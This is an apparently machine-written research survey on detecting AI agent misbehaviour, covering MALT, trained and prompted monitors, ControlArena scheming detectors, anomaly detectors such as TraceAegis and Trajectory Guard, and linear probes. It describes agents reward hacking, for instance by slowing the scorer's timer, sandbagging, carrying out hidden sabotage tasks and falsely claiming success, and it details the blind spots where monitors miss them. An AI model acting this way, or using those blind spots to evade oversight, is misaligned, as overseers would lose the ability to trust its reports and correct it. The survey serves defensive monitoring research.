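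### Natural and prompted misbehaviour in MALT

Some of the bad runs in MALT are natural, meaning that nobody asked the agent to misbehave. METR found them by searching its existing runs and having people read every candidate. There were 103 runs with reward hacking, 32 in which the agent gave up with plenty of its budget left, 15 in which it reasoned about features of the task, and 34 with other behaviour such as hardcoded answers.

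The other 1,505 bad runs are prompted, meaning that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was told to sandbag. They include 445 cases of sabotage, 419 refusals and 150 imitations of a weaker model. In the rest, the model solved only part of the task or reasoned about whether it should try. Instructing models to reward hack didn't work well, so all the reward hacking in MALT is natural, while almost all the sandbagging is prompted.

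The language models that METR used as detectors had no training on any of this. They read each transcript in chunks and gave a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. The best results were:

| | Reward hacking | Sandbagging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin of the bad runs | Natural | Almost all prompted |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| True positive rate at a 5% false positive rate | 87% | 78% |

The 5% is roughly the share of runs that METR's staff have time to reread during an evaluation.

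The detectors did better on the natural cases, even though many of the prompted ones are blatant. This may be because the two columns differ in behaviour as well as origin, and a reward hack leaves evidence in the submitted code. The natural cases are also only the ones that somebody found, so they may be easier to detect than those that were missed. The sample of 103 runs is small. Even if they were independent, the 87% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 92%.

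Some misses were surprisingly basic. In one run, an agent that had to speed up a piece of code replaced the function that reports the time so that the scorer's clock ran a thousand times too slowly. A comment in the agent's code described the trick. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as the detector, gave the run a 0 and wrote that the agent hadn't manipulated any timers. METR thinks better prompts, fine-tuning and stronger models would fix many such failures.

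The detectors' scores barely changed when METR had a model rewrite the agent's written reasoning to be shorter, vaguer, in a mixture of languages, or padded with irrelevant musings. The rewriting left the agent's actions untouched, so the test doesn't show how well the detectors would work if an agent also hid what it did.

Anyone who trains a classifier on MALT should check which model produced each run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced all the prompted sandbagging but none of the 1,014 human-reviewed benign runs, 988 of which came from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A classifier trained on the reviewed runs could therefore score excellently on sandbagging just by recognising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's style. This doesn't undermine METR's own results, since its detectors weren't trained on these runs and giving them the model's identity made no difference. Adding the 1,801 unreviewed Claude 3.7 Sonnet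 runs that METR presumes are benign can reduce the problem, though some of those labels will be wrong.

Long agent sessions like those in MALT seem to be harder to judge than short examples. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models, most of them low-cost, as detectors on reward-hacking examples from six public datasets. The best pooled AUROC was 0.962. But the four strongest models that ran on every dataset were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, the two collections of long tool-using sessions, than on the other four datasets. Their true positive rates were 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. The datasets also differ in their tasks, labels and mix of behaviours, so session length may not be the cause. Still, a high score on short examples is weak evidence that a detector will work on long agent sessions.

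### Training on a single-token answer

A company may have thousands of examples of one problem and almost none of the problem it worries about most. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tested whether training a monitor on the first helps it detect the second. For the first, they used 50,000 synthetic conversations, labelled by whether the user wanted help with a cyber attack. For the second, they used about 4,000 agent transcripts from ControlArena, an open-source collection of test environments. In some transcripts, the agent does only the coding job it was given, and in others it also carries out a harmful side task that the user didn't request.

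They trained versions of Qwen3, an open family of language models, to answer with a single token, the unit of text that a model produces at one time:

1. The prompt gives a criterion and a transcript, and tells the model to answer 1 if the transcript meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.
2. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The suspicion score is P(1) / (P(0) + P(1)). If P(1) is 0.3 and P(0) is 0.6, the score is 0.33.
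3. If the correct answer is 1, the loss is −ln P(1), here about 1.2. No other token contributes to the loss.
4. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole dataset.

The model then had to judge whether the agent in a transcript was doing something dangerous, which was a different question about a different kind of data. Training on the cyber conversations produced 75% of the improvement that training directly on agent transcripts did. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the untrained model had an AUROC of 0.80 and direct training raised it to 0.92, the cyber-trained model would reach 0.89.

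The other training sets, which covered chemical weapons and the deliberately unrelated task of classifying the sentiment of film reviews, helped less on this target. But training on film reviews worked surprisingly well on another test, spotting a model that was secretly working on a maths problem while it answered a biology question. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to how poorly calibrated the untrained model was on that test. So some of the gain in such experiments may come from learning to give sensible scores rather than from learning to recognise harm.

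Adding cyber conversations also helped when some agent transcripts were available for training. Performance was still improving when the mixture contained 14 times as much cyber data as agent data. This is useful for a team with few incident records, which might otherwise limit the cyber data for fear of training a classifier that detects only cyber content.

The training also improved detectors that reason before they answer, although it included no reasoning. After single-token training on the cyber data, Qwen3-8B's AUROC with reasoning rose from 0.84 to 0.94. Over eight attempts at the same transcript, the trained model mentioned the side task nearly every time, while the untrained model mentioned it sporadically. The trained model was also more likely to give a high score once it had noticed the side task. Martin and Roger compared single-token training with reinforcement learning, in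 which the model reasons and is rewarded when its final score is on the correct side of 50. The two gave similar results, and the best detector had single-token training followed by reinforcement learning. They caution that they didn't tune the reinforcement learning much.

Training gave most of the benefit even without the true labels. The model labelled the transcripts itself, using its reasoning mode, and then trained on those labels to give single-token answers. After five rounds, it performed almost as well as a model trained on the true labels. This could save a company a lot of reviewing, but a model that never recognises a kind of misbehaviour would label it "acceptable" in every round.

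The experiments show transfer between fairly clear cases. The cyber conversations came from a prompt with an instruction to avoid grey areas, and researchers had assigned the side tasks in the agent transcripts. Martin and Roger chose the learning rate by its results on the ControlArena test set, so the scores there are probably a little high. They also ran most of the experiments on one family of models.

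Other results on transfer are mixed. When Quan and colleagues held out each of their six datasets in turn, single-token training on the rest improved the average AUROC on five of them. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller Qwen3 model on 153,581 examples of harmful answers, biased reasoning and specification gaming. The model improved mostly on misbehaviour similar to the training examples, and not reliably on new strategies. This is compatible with the 75% figure, since, of the datasets Martin and Roger tried, the cyber data were the closest match to the agent transcripts.

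### Overflowing and sticking

A trained classifier may also stop following its prompt. Martin and Roger found two ways this happens. In the first, which they call "overflowing", a model trained to answer "is this a cyber attack?" also started to answer yes for chemical harm and misinformation, because it had learned to flag harm in general.

In the other failure, "sticking", the model keeps answering the question it was trained on when it is given a new one. After training on harmful requests, the model was given similar conversations with the question "is the user French?". It still answered yes when a conversation contained the kinds of harm it had seen in training, though it would have answered correctly before that training. This happened only when the new data closely resembled the training data.

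Overflowing may be harmless, or even welcome, if the company wants to know about any kind of harm. Sticking, which occurs when new logs resemble the training logs, is more worrying. Suppose a company trains a detector on its own logs to find leaked passwords, then changes the prompt to ask whether the agent exceeded its permissions. The new logs will look much like the old ones, so the detector might keep looking for passwords, and a test on the original question wouldn't reveal it.

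The remedy is to train the model on general instructions as well, so that its answers still depend on the prompt. But shuffling the two kinds of data together removes most of the effect of the classification training when the loss is averaged over tokens. Each classification example had only one token that counted towards the loss, while instruction examples averaged about 4,000. The 3,000 classification examples therefore contributed 3,000 tokens, against about 800 million from the 200,000 instruction examples.

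Martin and Roger therefore did all the classification training first and the instruction training afterwards. The resulting detector was about as good as one with classification training alone at each of the three model sizes they tried. The instruction training largely corrected both failures but slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. Multiplying the loss on the classification examples by 125 also reduced the dilution. A team that tries this should test the detector with several questions on the same transcripts, including some unrelated to harm.

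### Detectors tuned on synthetic transcripts

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, built detectors for scheming without any real examples of it. An agent schemes when it covertly pursues goals its users wouldn't want while appearing to cooperate. The detectors used only the messages, tool calls and outputs, because the agent's written reasoning may be misleading or unavailable.

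They made 1,000 transcripts with each of two methods, half of them scheming and half benign. In STRIDE, one model writes the entire session:

1. A scenario specifies a setting, a user's task and, for a bad run, a hidden aim.
2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the transcript in one response, including the output of every tool.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 rates how realistic it looks. If the rating is below 7 out of 10, Gemini revises it, usually three or four times.
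4. Gemini lists the messages that contain the misbehaviour, and Claude uses the list to check that the transcript matches the scenario.

At first, the third step made transcripts meant to show misbehaviour harmless, because Claude kept marking the misbehaviour as unrealistic and Gemini then removed it. Storf and colleagues fixed this by telling both models to leave the misbehaviour out of the realism check.

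In Gloom, the other method, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as the agent and another simulates the computer, inventing a result for each tool call. The agent therefore has to react to results it doesn't control. Gloom can also produce difficult benign examples by telling an agent to be clumsy but not malicious. Its transcripts are longer than STRIDE's, and the scheming is more often spread over several steps.

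The test set was more realistic, with 7,500 ControlArena runs in which GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro executed real code in five isolated environments. Half the runs had a secret side task, such as adding a hidden administrator account to a cloud system. Storf and colleagues removed the instruction to do this task from the transcript, and a program checked whether the agent had carried out the task.

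The experiments measured performance with a partial AUROC, which covers only false positive rates from 0 to 20%, since nobody would run a detector with a higher rate. The area under that part of the curve is divided by 0.2, so a perfect detector scores 1. A random detector scores 0.1, because the area under its diagonal line is 0.2² / 2 = 0.02. Partial AUROC is a sensible choice, although a 20% false positive rate is still far too high for detecting rare behaviour.

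Tuning began with 15 prompts and three language models. The combination of prompt and model that did best on the synthetic data from Gloom scored 0.853 on the test runs, and the one that did best on the data from STRIDE scored 0.866. The synthetic transcripts therefore contained useful information about how agents scheme in the test environments.

Further tuning mostly failed to help. Storf and colleagues revised the prompts by hand after studying the errors, and also used software that rewrites prompts automatically. Tuning a one-sentence prompt improved the detector on both the synthetic data and the test runs, but when they started with the best of the 15 prompts, the test score usually stayed level or fell. The one clear exception was the best STRIDE prompt, whose test score rose when people refined it by hand.

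Correcting one kind of error in a detector can create another. Telling it to be more suspicious of deleted files, for example, also raises its scores for harmless deletions. The successful detectors often responded to needlessly complicated code, or to comments in which the agent mentioned being subtle. They tended to miss agents that openly reported a suspicious action and gave it an innocent explanation.

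Better realism alone doesn't seem to be enough to overcome the plateau. To test whether unrealistic synthetic transcripts were the cause, Storf and colleagues instead tuned a detector on 1,000 separate ControlArena runs, and it scored 0.81 on the test set. However, they tried only a small amount of tuning and used runs from only some of the five environments.

The study is good evidence that a company can choose a prompt before it has any incidents. It's weaker evidence about real scheming, because researchers gave the agents in the test their hidden aims. It also isn't independent of the work on transfer, since Martin and Roger took their ControlArena transcripts from this project.

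### Prompted against fine-tuned detectors

Storf and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on one open model, Kimi K2.6. They used the 2,000 synthetic transcripts either to choose among the 15 prompts or to fine-tune the model. The table gives the partial AUROC in each test environment.

| What the agent works on | Basic prompt | Best of 15 prompts | Fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
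| Command-line tasks | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Banking, email and other assistant tasks | 0.731 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Cloud configuration | 0.922 | 0.937 | 0.943 |
| Code that controls its own oversight | 0.433 | 0.749 | 0.737 |
| Long office workflows | 0.479 | 0.784 | 0.826 |

Across all runs, the best prompt and the fine-tuned model both scored about 0.91, which was 0.19 above the basic prompt. Scores varied widely between environments. The overall figure also somewhat overstates performance, because the setup excluded transcripts of more than 24,000 tokens, including 45% of the office workflows.

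This may be compatible with the large gains from fine-tuning that Martin and Roger found, because they compared the trained model with the same model before training, using the same criteria. They showed that rewording the prompt made no difference, but they didn't search for a much better one. Fine-tuning also looks very effective on Kimi when compared with the basic prompt. A better prompt might therefore have achieved some of the gain on Qwen3.

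How the model gives its score may also matter. Martin and Roger computed the score from the probabilities the model gave to the answers 1 and 0, so it could take any value in between. Storf and colleagues had the model write a number from 1 to 10, but the only labels they trained it on were 1 for benign runs and 10 for scheming. At the highest learning rate, about 87% of its scores on held-out synthetic transcripts were 1 or 10. With so many ties, a team can't pick out the most suspicious sessions or set a threshold that flags only a few. Storf and colleagues avoided this by using a very low learning rate, which may also have limited what the model learned. They regard their result as a lower bound on what fine-tuning can do.

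The same problem affects prompted detectors. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to answer yes or no, its partial AUROC was only 0.27, compared with 0.905 when it gave a score from 1 to 10. Most teams would probably do best to ask for a graded score first, then try a dozen or so prompts, and use a fine-tuned detector only if it beats the best prompt on kinds of work that weren't in the training data. A small detector that has to read every session may be worth fine-tuning anyway, because running a large one would cost too much.

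### Labels from an instruction and labels from a reviewer

Researchers can produce many supposedly bad runs by telling an agent to misbehave, but the instruction alone is a poor label. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* initially labelled runs as scheming if the agent had been ordered to commit sabotage, and as honest otherwise. Some of these labels were wrong because agents refused or ignored the order, or cheated without one, for instance by making up the output of a successful test when the real test had failed.

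In the ControlArena data of Storf and colleagues, about 49% of the agents given a side task didn't complete it. If none of those agents had tried, labelling every run with a side task as bad would have made a perfect detector appear to miss 49% of the bad runs. Some probably tried and failed, so the actual figure would be lower. Storf and colleagues left out all these runs because they couldn't tell which agents had tried. That makes the remaining labels much more reliable, but the test can't measure whether a detector catches failed attempts, which a company would want to know about. The researchers also labelled every run without a side task as benign, whatever the agent did.

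A human reviewer can judge what actually happened, including misbehaviour that nobody requested. But reviewers mostly read what a search or another model selects for them. The project in *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* used language models to find doubtful labels and had people make many of the final decisions. This corrects the easy mistakes but tends to leave the hard ones, which makes detectors based on similar models look better than they are. The effect may be small. In the project's example, 4% of the labels are wrong and a detector disagrees with 60% of those, which would inflate its accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points.

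Reviewers may also disagree about what an agent intended. Yang and colleagues labelled a response as specification gaming only if two experts agreed, but a test that leaves out disputed cases is easier than real use. The researchers also paired each bad response with a benign response to the same request, so a detector can't score well by recognising the task. HackBench, a dataset introduced in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), has labels for the individual commands that make up a reward hack, so a detector gets no credit if it flags the right session because of a harmless step.

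A team can combine the two kinds of label by instructing agents to misbehave, using a program to confirm which of them did, and having people read the failed attempts and a random sample of the runs with no such instruction. It should then report the detector's results on prompted and natural cases separately. An average over MALT's bad runs, for instance, would mostly reflect how well a detector catches Claude 3.7 Sonnet misbehaving when told to.

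## Experiments with detectors built from records of normal runs

A detector that learns only from normal runs avoids much of this labelling, though its builders still need examples of misbehaviour to find out whether it works. The basic recipe has three steps:

1. Train a model on records of normal behaviour, so that it can score how unusual a new record is.
2. Fit a probability distribution to the scores of normal records.
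3. Decide on an acceptable false alarm rate, and set the threshold at the score that normal records exceed only that often.

### Setting the threshold on a self-driving car

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used this method to predict when a simulated self-driving car was about to crash or leave the road. They trained several autoencoders, like those in Keevers's digit experiment, on 124,638 camera images they recorded during normal driving. An image's score is its reconstruction error, here the mean squared difference between its original and reconstructed pixels. Images of heavy rain at night get high scores because the autoencoders only learned to reconstruct roads in good conditions.

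They then fitted a gamma distribution to the errors on normal images. This distribution covers only positive numbers and has a long right tail, and sums of squared pixel errors roughly follow it. If F(x) is the share of the fitted distribution at or below x, and ε is the acceptable false alarm rate, the threshold is

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

In the worked example, the fitted distribution has a shape parameter of 15 and a rate parameter of 392, which gives a mean error of 15/392, or about 0.038. The threshold is about 0.065 for ε = 1% and about 0.056 for ε = 5%, so the monitor raises alarms more readily at 5%. The monitor averages the error over the last few frames before comparing it with the threshold, so that one odd frame doesn't set off an alarm.

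The tests covered three driving systems on three tracks, in normal conditions and with added rain, snow, fog or changing light. The table shows the results for one of the two best autoencoders. An alarm counted as correct only if it came at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

| Accepted false alarm rate | Measured in normal conditions | Measured in changed conditions | Crashes and departures predicted |
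| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 77% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 56% |

The formula kept false alarms within the accepted rate when conditions matched those in the training images. In changed conditions, the false alarm rate was more than twice the accepted rate at the first setting and five times at the second. Lowering the accepted rate further made the monitor useless because it predicted almost nothing.

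A fitted distribution can also put the threshold in the wrong place. One of the other models, which predicted each frame from the frames before it, had an AUROC of 0.915, close to the 0.924 of the autoencoder in the table. But its threshold at the 5% setting was evidently far too high, since the model raised almost no false alarms in normal conditions and predicted only 10% of the crashes and departures.

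A team can avoid this problem by setting the threshold directly from the scores of normal sessions kept out of training, without modelling their distribution. If the team flags any session that scores above the highest of n such scores, the next normal session has a 1 in n + 1 chance of causing a false alarm, provided it comes from the same source as the others. A false alarm rate of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 held-out sessions.

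The threshold becomes outdated when normal conditions change. Stocco and Tonella (2020), in *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, drove the simulated car in light rain, which it mostly handled well, and the false alarm rate rose from 5.1% to 13.5%. They then collected images that had set off an alarm although the driving system was confident, and retrained the monitor with them. False alarms in light rain fell to 1.1%. The monitor still detected both failures that occurred, but two cases are too few to show that it had lost no sensitivity.

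Stocco and Tonella warn that if the car happens to cope with a situation that should count as abnormal, retraining makes the monitor less sensitive to similar ones. An agent monitor could lose sensitivity in the same way if its team retrains it on every alert that led to no visible harm, since some of those alerts will have been near misses. Using the agent's confidence to pick the harmless alerts would be worse, because an agent that misbehaves on purpose may be confident.

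### One clinic visit through TraceAegis

TraceAegis, the rule-based detector of Liu, Ruan and colleagues, works only from the tool calls that a gateway records. Their clinic agent fetches a list of accepted symptom keywords, asks a second tool which departments suit the patient's keywords, and then fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress would pass through TraceAegis like this:

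1. In past runs, the agent always fetched the keywords first and the recommendation second. It sometimes went to orthopaedics before psychiatry and sometimes the other way round. TraceAegis therefore puts the keyword tool on level 1, the recommendation tool on level 2 and both departments on level 3.
2. It splits each past run so that every piece contains one department. One piece is keywords → recommendation → orthopaedics, and another is keywords → recommendation → psychiatry.
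3. A language model turns each piece into a rule and merges the rules for similar pieces. If patients with knee, arm and ankle pain all went to orthopaedics, the merged rule lists all three.
4. The new run is keywords → recommendation → orthopaedics → psychiatry. TraceAegis splits it into the same two pieces. Both have occurred before, so the run passes the check on order.
5. A language model compares the patient's keywords with the two rules. Ankle pain fits the first and psychological distress fits the second, so the run counts as normal.

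The check in step 5 is lenient, because one matching keyword is enough and extra keywords don't count against the run. Suppose a patient reports a sore throat and chest pain, and the agent fetches only the ear, nose and throat checklist. The sore throat fits the rule, so the run would probably pass even though the agent didn't send the patient to cardiology. TraceAegis also never discards an ordering it has found in a past run, so one bad run in the history permanently widens what counts as normal.

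For the main test, Liu, Ruan and colleagues built the clinic agent and an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. They made 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent. Half the abnormal runs had a sequence of calls that didn't occur in normal runs, for instance because a user asked the clinic agent to search for sensitive files. The other half had a normal sequence but the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

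The TraceAegis paper compared its detector with the same language models judging the runs without it. The table shows the combination with the highest F1 for each agent. The false alarms are calculated from the reported precision and accuracy, which imply a test on 300 abnormal and 300 normal runs.

| | Clinic (DeepSeek-V3) | Purchasing (GPT-OSS-120B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal runs flagged, model alone | 233 | 147 |
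| Abnormal runs flagged, TraceAegis | 289 | 280 |
| Normal runs flagged, model alone | 15 | 7 |
| Normal runs flagged, TraceAegis | 10 | 18 |

That is a large gain in detection, but a false positive rate of 3% to 6% is high for everyday use. At the higher rate, a company with 1,000 purchase requests a day would get about 60 false alarms a day. All 20 of the abnormal purchasing runs that TraceAegis missed had a familiar sequence but the wrong content. With a smaller language model, Gemma 3 27B, it missed 86 of the 150 runs of that kind, so the accuracy of the second check depends on the model that carries it out.

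When the runs were not split, the language model wrote rules that mixed several departments together, and F1 on the clinic runs fell from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B.

The researchers also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The agent works in five stages, the last two of which are checking the running program and writing a report. In one attack, a red team hid instructions in a configuration file in a code repository. After fetching the file, the agent wrote its report before checking the program, which made the report incomplete or wrong. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 crafted anomalies in the sequence of calls. This is a true positive rate of 94.3%, though the researchers call it accuracy. They give no false alarm rate for the company's normal runs.

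All three agents follow a nearly fixed workflow, which suits TraceAegis. If the clinic agent calls its tools in a new order, something has probably gone wrong. But a coding agent may use its tools in a new order in almost every session, and a detector of this type would either flag most of its work or need a very long record of normal runs.

### A small sequence model against language-model judges

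Laksh Advani, an independent researcher, built *Trajectory Guard* to check an agent's steps fast enough to run on every task. Averaging the steps had failed, so this detector reads them in order:

1. One small network turns the description of the task into a vector of 128 numbers.
2. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, turns the agent's steps into another vector of 128 numbers.
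3. A third network tries to reconstruct the steps from that second vector.

Training has two aims, and the loss adds them together:

L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

The first term is small when a task's vector is closer to its own steps than to the steps of other tasks by at least 1. This teaches the model which plans suit which tasks. The second term is the reconstruction error, as in the self-driving monitor, and it teaches the model what an orderly plan looks like. On a validation set, the first term alone gave an F1 of 0.82, the second alone 0.75, and the two together 0.92.

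Advani trained the model on 5,752 normal trajectories from two public datasets. To make anomalies for testing, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into other normal trajectories. In one example, a customer wants to check roaming charges and upgrade a phone, and the altered plan also includes a search for new applications to download. Advani chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a validation set with GPT-5's anomalies, rather than setting it from an accepted false alarm rate. The threshold therefore suits errors of that kind and frequency.

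F1 combines precision P and recall R, which is another name for the true positive rate:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of bad runs flagged, FP the number of acceptable runs flagged and FN the number of bad runs missed. The formula doesn't include acceptable runs that weren't flagged. Trajectory Guard scored 0.88 on one dataset and 0.94 on the other. The table shows its results for the two datasets combined, alongside those of the language models that Advani used as judges.

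| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time per trajectory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 892 ms |

Trajectory Guard missed 9% of the bad runs and Gemini missed 2%, although their scores of 0.92 and 0.95 are close. Trajectory Guard does save time, but the comparison is rough because it ran on a local graphics processor, while Gemini, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek ran on their providers' servers. On an ordinary processor, Trajectory Guard took 161 ms. Half a second probably matters little when each of an agent's steps takes several seconds. The more convincing use for such a small model is as the first of two stages.

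These F1 scores also depend on the share of bad runs in the test set, which was nearly half (836 damaged trajectories and 1,000 good ones). With a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.94, the detector caught about 761 bad runs and wrongly flagged about 49 good ones, a false positive rate of about 5%. If only 2% of runs were bad, the same detector would have a precision of about 0.28 and an F1 of about 0.42.

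The model's F1 fell from 0.96 on sessions of two to five steps to 0.87 on those of eleven or more, with precision in particular dropping beyond ten steps. A long normal session doesn't fit well into 128 numbers, so the model reconstructs it badly and may flag it by mistake. Many real agent sessions are far longer than eleven steps.

### Training a detector to find the faulty step

TrajAD departs further from the basic recipe, because Liu, Zhang and colleagues also trained it on bad trajectories made by damaging good ones. Suppose a correct run consists of picking up a mug, washing it and putting it away. To make a run that wastes effort, the program might insert a second wash after the first, and the label would be "anomaly, step 3". The researchers paired each damaged run with its original to build TrajBench, a dataset of 63,484 trajectories covering 13 tasks in reasoning, mathematics, programming,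 web navigation and embodied AI.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to read a trajectory, judge whether it was anomalous and identify the faulty step. On test runs from the same 13 tasks, it reached an F1 of 81.8%, averaged over the normal and anomalous classes, compared with 70.4% before fine-tuning. None of the models tested without fine-tuning had more than 8 billion parameters, so their poor results are weak evidence of how much a larger model would miss.

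In preliminary tests, models asked to find the faulty step gave the right step number about 71.5% of the time, often without having identified the error. This may be because the program mostly damaged steps in the middle, which makes the number easier to guess. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore counted an answer as correct only if the model also reproduced text resembling the faulty step. By this measure, TrajAD scored 53.8% and none of the untrained models scored above 9.1%. That is a big improvement, but an agent that relied on TrajAD would often go back to the wrong point.

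TrajAD also raises many false alarms. Its precision and recall were about 82% on a balanced test, so its false positive rate was probably near 17%. Each check during a session could interrupt good work. TrajBench contains finished trajectories, so scores on it don't measure how often this would happen with unfinished ones.

To test TrajAD on unfamiliar work, the researchers left all the embodied tasks out of training. F1 on those tasks was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% for a model trained on them, but the score for locating the faulty step dropped from 52.5% to 38.3%. The detector can evidently recognise these errors in a new kind of task. The experiment doesn't test new kinds of error, because the same procedure produced the errors in every domain.

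Adding training data didn't always help. F1 peaked at 85.3% with 50,000 examples and fell to 81.8% with 60,000. The researchers attributed the drop to the extra data interfering with what the model had learned. It might also be ordinary variation between training runs. If so, a difference of three or four points between two detectors is weak evidence that one is better.

### Do artificial anomalies resemble real ones?

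The obvious objection to these experiments is that a detector could become very good at finding loops and malformed tool calls and still miss the behaviour a company most needs to know about. A repeated wash or a stray search for applications is very different from an agent quietly copying a customer list.

*Trajectory Guard* comes closest to answering it, with tests on two outside collections. The detector flagged 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems and 86% of 3,802 runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark. Neither test included normal runs from the same source, which Advani says were lacking, so a detector that flagged every run would have scored 100%. Trajectory Guard may have reacted partly to an unfamiliar log format, which recall alone can't rule out.

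RAS-Eval does include normal runs. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, found 605 usable ones in the same release and trained classifiers on both normal and attacked runs. The study also shows that the attacks replace tool inputs, outputs or both in runs by a single model. Like the attacks in Advani's own test data, they are deliberate manipulations, not records of agents that went wrong in ordinary use.

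One of Zavrak's classifiers caught 87% of attacks that changed both inputs and outputs, but only 37% of those that changed just an input, such as one file path. The lower rate is a concern for detecting subtle misbehaviour, because a leak may differ from normal work in a single argument. Detection also depends on which parts of the tool calls the detector can read. With only the tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the inputs, the AUROC was 0.64. With the text of inputs and responses it was 0.92, and simpler classifiers using the same text reached 0.975. A company that keeps this text out of its logs for privacy would lose most of the evidence.

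Zavrak also tested whether normal sessions can make up for a shortage of labels, and found little benefit. With 5% of the labels, a classifier first trained on unlabelled normal sessions had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.71 for one without that training. With all the labels, both scored about 0.94.

Artificial data can also contain shortcuts unrelated to behaviour. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector of planted instructions that was trained on trajectories generated by a single model. Each trajectory was set in an invented world with its own people and companies, and some worlds contained mostly attacks. A lookup table based only on each run's world classified 86.9% of the test runs correctly, compared with 55.0% for always guessing the more common class. A detector trained on such data could score well by recognising company names.

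This may be why some detectors do no better than chance on a second benchmark. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes several that were trained on one collection of hijacked agents and then ranked runs from another. Their AUROC was between 0.473 and 0.520, where 0.5 is chance. One flagged 22.4% of the harmless runs and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. The same kinds of detector reached 0.741 to 0.996 on the second collection after training on other tasks from it, so that collection wasn't simply too hard.

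An artificial test may still be good enough for choosing between detectors, even if its scores don't carry over to real use. *DataTrace* (2026) tests language models on finding the cause of faults in data pipelines, using both injected faults and ten real incidents. The real faults were almost all logic mistakes that produced no error message, and none matched an injected type. Yet three models ranked in the same order on both sets. The injected faults weren't easier, since the best model found the cause in 43% of them and 70% of the real ones. With only three models and ten incidents, this is weak evidence, but it fits what Storf and colleagues found when they used synthetic transcripts to choose a prompt.

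The best way to settle the question is to label what goes wrong in real runs. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 31,264 runs in which agents used tools to carry out benchmark tasks. Three of the researchers had also worked on TrajAD. The anomalies arose without anyone altering the runs, and they included agents ignoring errors, committing themselves on weak evidence, and writing to a file before resolving an ambiguity. An anomaly appeared in 9.3% of the runs that passed the benchmark's own check.

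A 12-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on these labels reached an F1 of 0.73 on test data in which 14.8% of the runs were anomalous. GPT-5.4, given only a prompt, scored about 0.43. Models that had not been trained on the data flagged 42% to 50% of all runs. The fine-tuned detector flagged 18.2% of the runs and caught 81% of the anomalies, so about two-thirds of its alerts were correct. The labels matched human reviewers' verdicts on 93.3% of a 300-run sample.

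So detectors can learn to find naturally occurring anomalies, at least when they train on examples of them. This doesn't show that detectors trained on artificial anomalies can do the same. The natural anomalies in *OpenClawBench* are also mostly carelessness. None of these experiments measures how well a detector built from normal runs catches an agent that deliberately does harm while making its work look ordinary.

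Omissions are a particular problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that an omission barely changes the shape of a run, because what remains looks like ordinary text and tool use. It cites a study of agents that falsely claimed success, in which five language-model judges with five kinds of prompt never got above an AUROC of 0.65. The document agent that skipped two files but claimed to have read all ten would be a case of omission, and so would the clinic agent that forgot cardiology.

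A team that has only artificial anomalies can still make its test harder. It can hold out whole types of damage, take good and bad runs from the same sources, have a different language model write the test runs, and check how well a lookup table of names does on those runs. None of these steps requires new labels, and a detector that fails such a test is unlikely to do better on real misbehaviour.

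## Experiments with classifiers that read a model's internal activations

When an agent falsely claims success, its model's internal activations may contain evidence that the transcript lacks. For example, the activations may encode that two files failed to open while the agent writes that it read all ten. Probes look for such evidence directly in the activations.

### How a linear probe works

A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and each layer of the model updates that vector. These numbers are the activations. A linear probe checks whether some weighted sum of them differs between, say, honest and dishonest answers. The simplest recipe, which Anthropic used in 2024, has four steps:

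1. Collect two sets of text that contrast in the property of interest.
2. Run both sets through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the vectors in each set, which gives μ₁ for the bad set and μ₀ for the good one. The probe's direction is w = μ₁ − μ₀.
4. Record the activations x of a new text and compute its score, s = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with μ₁ = (3, 1) and μ₀ = (1, 1). Then w = (2, 0), so the second number doesn't affect the score. A new text at (2.5, 4) scores 5, which is closer to the average score for bad texts (6) than to the average for good ones (2).

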